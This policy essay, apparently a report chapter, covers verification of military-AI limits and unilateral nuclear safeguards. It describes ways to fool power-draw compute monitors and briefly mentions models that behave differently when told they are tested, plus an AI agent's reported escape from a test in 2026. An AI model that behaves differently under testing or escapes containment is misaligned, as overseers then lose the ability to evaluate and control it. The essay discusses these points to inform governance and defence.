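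## Limits that can be checked and safeguards a state can adopt alone

If Washington and Beijing agreed that autonomous boats near Taiwan must shut down after six hours, each would want to verify that the other's boats did. Methods for verifying limits on military AI are mostly undeveloped, and some limits may never be checkable. But a state can also make miscalculation less likely by changing its own forces, whatever its rivals do.

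### Why missiles are easier to check

*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) proposes a freeze on strategic missile launchers and bombers. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, and China has an estimated 550. Each country could check much of the freeze with satellites, which can photograph silos, bombers and submarines in port.

Inspectors can take measurements where satellites are not enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked alike from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

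No detector can check limits on software. A drone looks the same whether or not its program waits for an operator's approval, and its owner can load a different program soon after inspectors leave. Even inspectors who had a copy of the program could not be sure what it would do in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz write that there is no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

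Civilian and military uses also overlap, since the same chips can run a shopping assistant or software that plans air strikes. Fujimoto and Benz compare this to biology, where many laboratories do work that could serve either purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no formal verification system, despite decades of negotiation.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because a rival that inspected targeting software could learn to fool it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) treat this conflict between openness and security as the central political obstacle to some agreements. They also stress how hard it is to prove a negative. Even if a government shows inspectors a model that obeys the rules, it can't easily prove that it has no other model.

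They estimate that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They rate verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after the same effort.

### What inspectors could look at

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check large AI projects. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying need little new technology. Security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters need much more research before states could rely on them. The six methods are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so they would miss many of the small, specialised models used in weapons.

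| What inspectors check | Methods that exist | Methods still experimental or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Satellites, spying, counting chips on site | Registers that track each chip |
| Large training runs | Interviews, whistleblowers, spying | Power sensors, cable taps, features inside chips |
| Weapons in service | Counting them, measuring size and fuel capacity | Checks on their software |
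| Test records | Reading the documents | Repeating tests in a jointly trusted data centre |
| Logs after an incident | Comparing both sides' records | Logs that nobody can rewrite unnoticed |

Data centres are the easiest part of AI development to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large ones are. Inspectors could skip sites with too few chips for a big training run, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that developers may learn to train one model across many small sites. If an agreement exempted sites with fewer than 1,000 chips, a state could then link 20 sites of 900 chips each and train a model on 18,000.

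Counting chips also does not show what they are being used for. Inspectors might find out by measuring the electric current the chips draw, because training a model produces a different pattern from running one. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), for example, describes software that learned to recognise training from recorded examples. Such software can miss training that is disguised in ways the examples did not include.

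*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that is built from recordings of permitted work alone and flags anything different as suspicious. In a test on one chip, it caught all 188 episodes in which bursts of training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore alarms from single chips, since a large training run uses thousands at once. A more serious weakness is that the operator can cheat while inspectors record the permitted work. Those recordings set the alarm threshold, and adding about 90 seconds of training to half an hour of them made the monitor completely miss one way of hiding training. The monitor still detected undisguised training, so a simple test would not have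 exposed the cheating.

A power meter is also a poor guide to how much work a chip has done. Suppose an operator's declared work could plausibly use between 80 and 100 units of energy. The operator can do it with 80 and spend the other 20 on secret work, and the meter reading of 100 will still be plausible. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that this method could hide work equal to at least 41 per cent of a machine's declared capacity. The tightest extra restrictions, which included repeating the declared work, lowered the limit on hidden work to about 6 per cent. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that is equivalent to about 6,000 chips, which is more than enough for a specialised military model.

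*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A tap on each cable would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later demand the original data, check it against the hash and have a secure facility examine it. The device was still a proposal in June 2026, and Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It would not detect someone carrying a finished model out of the building on a disk.

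For weapons already in service, physical limits work better than limits on software. If a boat carries only enough fuel for 240 kilometres, no software update can make it travel 4,800. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) suggest banning autonomous nuclear weapons. They think the ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that a state could not evade it by relabelling a nuclear vehicle as conventional. Inspectors could see whether a submarine has room for a crew, but not whether its software needs the crew's permission to fire.

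Test records could show whether an army had tested how its software handles jamming or civilian aircraft. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers checking that developers tested properly to be part of AI verification. But the records may describe an older version of the software, and some models behave differently when told they are being tested. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre whose equipment both sides have checked. A state might let its rival test a secret model there without letting the rival copy it, but the rival still would not know whether the state's ships used the same model.

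Logs would be most useful after an incident, but the other side would suspect forgery. If two navies exchanged hashes of their vessels' logs every day, either could later reveal one log and prove that nobody had changed it since the exchange. The hashes would not reveal what the logs contained. But they could not prove that a log was complete and truthful in the first place, and a vessel's last records may be lost if it sinks.

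### A promise about nuclear command networks

Suppose the United States and China promised that no AI would ever start an attack on each other's nuclear command networks, much as Sisson and Jiang have proposed. China would want evidence that American AI agents were keeping that promise.

Counting chips would not provide it, because an agent that breaks into networks needs only a few. Whistleblowers are also less likely to expose a small project. If each person who knows about a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 500 people has a 99 per cent chance of exposure that year, while a team of ten has about a 10 per cent chance.

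Washington could show Beijing its written orders to cyber units, but it could easily write a different set. It could also program its AI agents to avoid the internet addresses of China's nuclear command networks, but China would have to identify those networks, which would amount to giving the Americans a list of targets. Hashing the addresses would not hide them, because the older standard format has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and a computer could hash them all in minutes and look for matches.

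Records of human approval could show that a state had kept its promise, but producing them could make a crisis worse. An American officer could electronically sign every cyber operation before it began, and the daily exchange of hashes would establish the date. Suppose China then caught an American AI agent attacking its nuclear command network. To prove that it had kept its promise, the United States would have to produce an order showing that a person had deliberately chosen the attack, which China would find far more alarming than a malfunction. If the United States had no order to produce, it would be admitting a violation, and China would still wonder whether an order existed.

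A ban on any AI agent inside a nuclear command network would be easier to check, because it would not matter who had given the order. China could look for intruders on its own equipment, without American inspectors. Its experts might still blame the wrong country, mistake a human hacker for an agent or miss a skilled intruder. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) includes a prohibition on "Offensive AI Capacities". This sounds broader and would be harder to check, because an agent that finds flaws for engineers to repair can also find flaws to attack.

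Neither side could verify these promises the way inspectors verified the ban on the SS-20. States have sometimes lived with that. Harack and colleagues think the great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without verification partly because they doubted that a secret violation would seriously threaten them. (The Soviet Union went on to violate it on a large scale.)

A secret attack on nuclear command would be much more threatening. A study group convened in 2016 concluded that no nuclear-armed state can assume its nuclear systems are free of intruders, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023). The group also thought that technical cybersecurity alone could not provide enough confidence. A state does not need anyone's agreement to build a force that could still retaliate after losing part of its command system, and with such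 a force it would have less to fear from a broken promise.

### Testing and fail-safe reviews

Realistic testing guards against software that works on a test range but picks the wrong target in smoke, under jamming or in crowded airspace, but it takes a lot of time. If a system makes no mistakes in 1,000 realistic trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a mistake. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, Patriot batteries would have made about four mistakes over Iraq in 2003 if each of the 41,000 coalition sorties had given them one chance to make a mistake. An army may also have to repeat the trials after a major software update.

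Testing is less useful for nuclear command. Shanahan points out that no simulation can reproduce the whole system in a real crisis, and calls exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems. That makes nearly 5,000 pairs of systems that might affect each other in unexpected ways, not counting the intelligence and conventional systems that feed into them.

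In a fail-safe review, a state examines its safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use. The United States carried out one in 2022, and Su and colleagues want future reviews to cover failures of AI models. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) adds specific questions, such as whether somebody could corrupt the data and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. It recommends repeating the reviews as the technology changes.

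Shanahan would also require intelligence staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. A similar rule for other operations would have required staff to disclose that a chatbot was used in preparing the report that nearly led American forces to board a merchant ship in 2026.

Reviews are cheap compared with weapons, but they take experts away from other work and require access to closely guarded systems. The finished report also lists a country's nuclear weaknesses, so it would be valuable to foreign spies.

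Some safeguards are worth sharing with an enemy. Harack and colleagues write that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. But a state is more likely to trust a safeguard it has built itself. When the United States considered offering Pakistan sensitive nuclear control technology, the Pakistani government worried that the technology might let the Americans disable Pakistan's weapons.

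### Separate sensors and networks

A second, independent warning sensor prevents one fault from producing two matching alarms. To be independent, it needs its own data, software and engineers, and preferably a different supplier. Its operators may spend decades confirming what the first sensor reported, so it will look wasteful to anyone trying to cut the defence budget.

Separating nuclear from conventional networks reduces the danger of entanglement and makes it harder for a software error to spread between them. Kimball wants AI tools used for early warning to have no physical connection to launch authority. He also wants automatic "firebreaks" to block any step towards nuclear use that a person has not approved. According to *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, the OpenAI agent's escape from a test in July 2026 shows the need for several such barriers, although it does not show that an AI model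 could get into nuclear command.

The Pentagon is moving toward linking its nuclear and conventional command networks. Fujimoto and Benz note that its plan to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces includes nuclear command. A shared network gives commanders more information and more ways to send an order if some links fail. Separating the networks would lose some of these benefits and require duplicate satellites and radios. It might also make an enemy more willing to attack the conventional network, because the risk of a nuclear response would be lower.

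Nor is cutting the cable always enough. Stuxnet reached Iranian computers that had no internet connection, probably on USB drives.

### Automatic halts

An automatic halt stops weapons from attacking new targets until a person restarts them. It is meant to contain a clash that escalates before leaders hear about it. In the earlier example, with a reply every minute, the thirtieth reply was 237 times as large as the first act. If a halt ended the exchange at the fifth reply, that reply would be only about 2.5 times as large as the first act. The other side could keep attacking, but its machines would have no new attacks to respond to.

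At a summit in Seoul in 2024, technology companies promised something similar for models whose risks became intolerable. Su and colleagues suggest that such a shutdown mechanism could prevent unintended nuclear escalation.

The main drawback is that an enemy could trigger the halt on purpose, perhaps with a few decoys, and attack while the weapons were idle. A navy could reduce this danger by keeping the trigger secret and letting its ships still shoot down missiles during a halt. A halt that could block an ordered nuclear retaliation would be much harder to justify, because an enemy who learned to trigger it could disable the deterrent without attacking it.

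### Forces and plans that allow leaders to wait

Survivable forces reduce the risk that leaders will launch on a doubtful warning because they fear losing the chance to retaliate. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 180 of them. If leaders think an alarm has a 91 per cent chance of being real, as in the earlier crisis example, they expect to lose about 164 warheads by waiting. If the attack could destroy only 40, they would expect to lose about 36, and they would have 160 left even in the worst case. They could then wait to check the alarm, even though it is no more reliable than before.

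Such forces are expensive. The United States expects to spend well over $100 billion on a dozen new missile submarines. Submarines are also harder to reach by radio than silos, so a government has to pay for communications that can also survive an attack.

A state with survivable forces can then change its plans. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation, so that a false warning would not force an immediate choice. Some would go further and de-alert their missiles, making them physically slower to launch, for example by storing the warheads elsewhere. *Beyond the Rome Declaration* points out that de-alerting reduces the pressure to act on a warning.

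De-alerting can make a crisis more dangerous. If both sides start putting warheads back on missiles, each may think the other is preparing to attack, and whoever finishes first has a temporary advantage. A government could avoid that race by keeping its missiles ready but planning never to fire on warning alone. If the warning was real, it might lose many of its land-based missiles. Its rival could not verify the policy and would gain little reassurance, but its own leaders would have more time to decide.

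### Whether restraint gives away an advantage

An army that tests its drones for two years may have to fight one that fielded its drones after two months and has been correcting them in combat since. Baker and colleagues accept a version of this objection for the largest AI projects, where a state that restrains itself alone may weaken its own industry and still face the dangers of everyone else's systems.

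The usual reply is that unreliable weapons endanger their owner first. The Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen in 2003, and a government that launched nuclear weapons on a false warning would probably provoke a nuclear attack on its own cities. According to an article in War on the Rocks, AI systems are also open to cyberattack, so a hastily built one could give an enemy a way into nuclear command.

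Suppose a rushed system would raise a country's chance of winning a limited war from 50 to 55 per cent. If victory is worth 100 points, the system's advantage is worth 5 points in a war. If the chance of such a war is 2 per cent a year, the expected gain is 0.1 points a year. If the system also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting an accidental war that would mean a loss of 1,000 points, the expected loss is 1 point a year, ten times the gain. During a war, the gain is larger than the expected loss because the advantage is then worth the full 5 points. This helps explain why armies test less thoroughly once fighting has begun, when a mistake is also most likely to widen a war.

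The reply is a stronger argument for reliability than for restraint. Software that tracked a rival's missile launchers perfectly might still frighten the rival into firing early. Governments have strong selfish reasons to test their systems and review their safeguards, but weaker ones to separate networks or slow down their own launches, because part of the benefit of those steps goes to the other side.

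Most of these measures do not require a state to give up AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), critics discuss only a small portion of what matters about AI's nuclear uses. A blanket refusal to use AI could do harm, for example by ruling out better checks on alarms.

The objection is strongest for a weak nuclear power. A country with ten launchers and no missile submarines cannot simply wait out a warning, however well it tests its software. Its stronger rival can help by not tracking those launchers constantly in peacetime. The rival would lose some chance of a successful first strike, but Schelling thought giving that up could be worthwhile.
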